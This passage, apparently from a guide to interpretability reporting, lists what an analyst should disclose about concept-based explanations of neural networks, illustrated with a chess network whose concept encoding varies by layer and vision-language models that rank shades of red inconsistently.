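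2. The three sets of data. Where did the concept, reference and class examples come from, how many were there, and which subgroups do the class examples include? For extracted concepts, the analyst should describe the images used to train the dictionary and to name its directions.
3. The layer, how the analyst chose it, and whether other layers give the same result.
4. The ranking rule, including any baseline, and how much of the logit the list leaves unexplained.
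5. The uncertainty, measured over new samples of examples and, for a trained dictionary, over several random seeds.
6. The interventions. What did the analyst change, by how much, and what happened to the prediction? This includes tests that contradicted the ranking.

A reader's impression of the whole network can depend on which layer is examined. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. A report based only on an early layer could make the network's play seem more human than it is.

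An analyst describing the data should also say where the concept labels came from. Barbiero and colleagues gave three vision-language models copies of an image in increasingly strong shades of red. The models' rankings by redness mostly disagreed with one another and differed considerably from the true order. Two of the models sometimes changed their answer when the same two images appeared in the opposite order. If such a model supplied the labels, "red" in the explanation may not mean what a reader expects, so the analyst should have people check a sample of them.

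Finally, the analyst should list every concept tested, including those with low scores. Otherwise, a reader who sees no hospital tag among the relevant features can't tell whether tags have no effect on the model or nobody tested for them.
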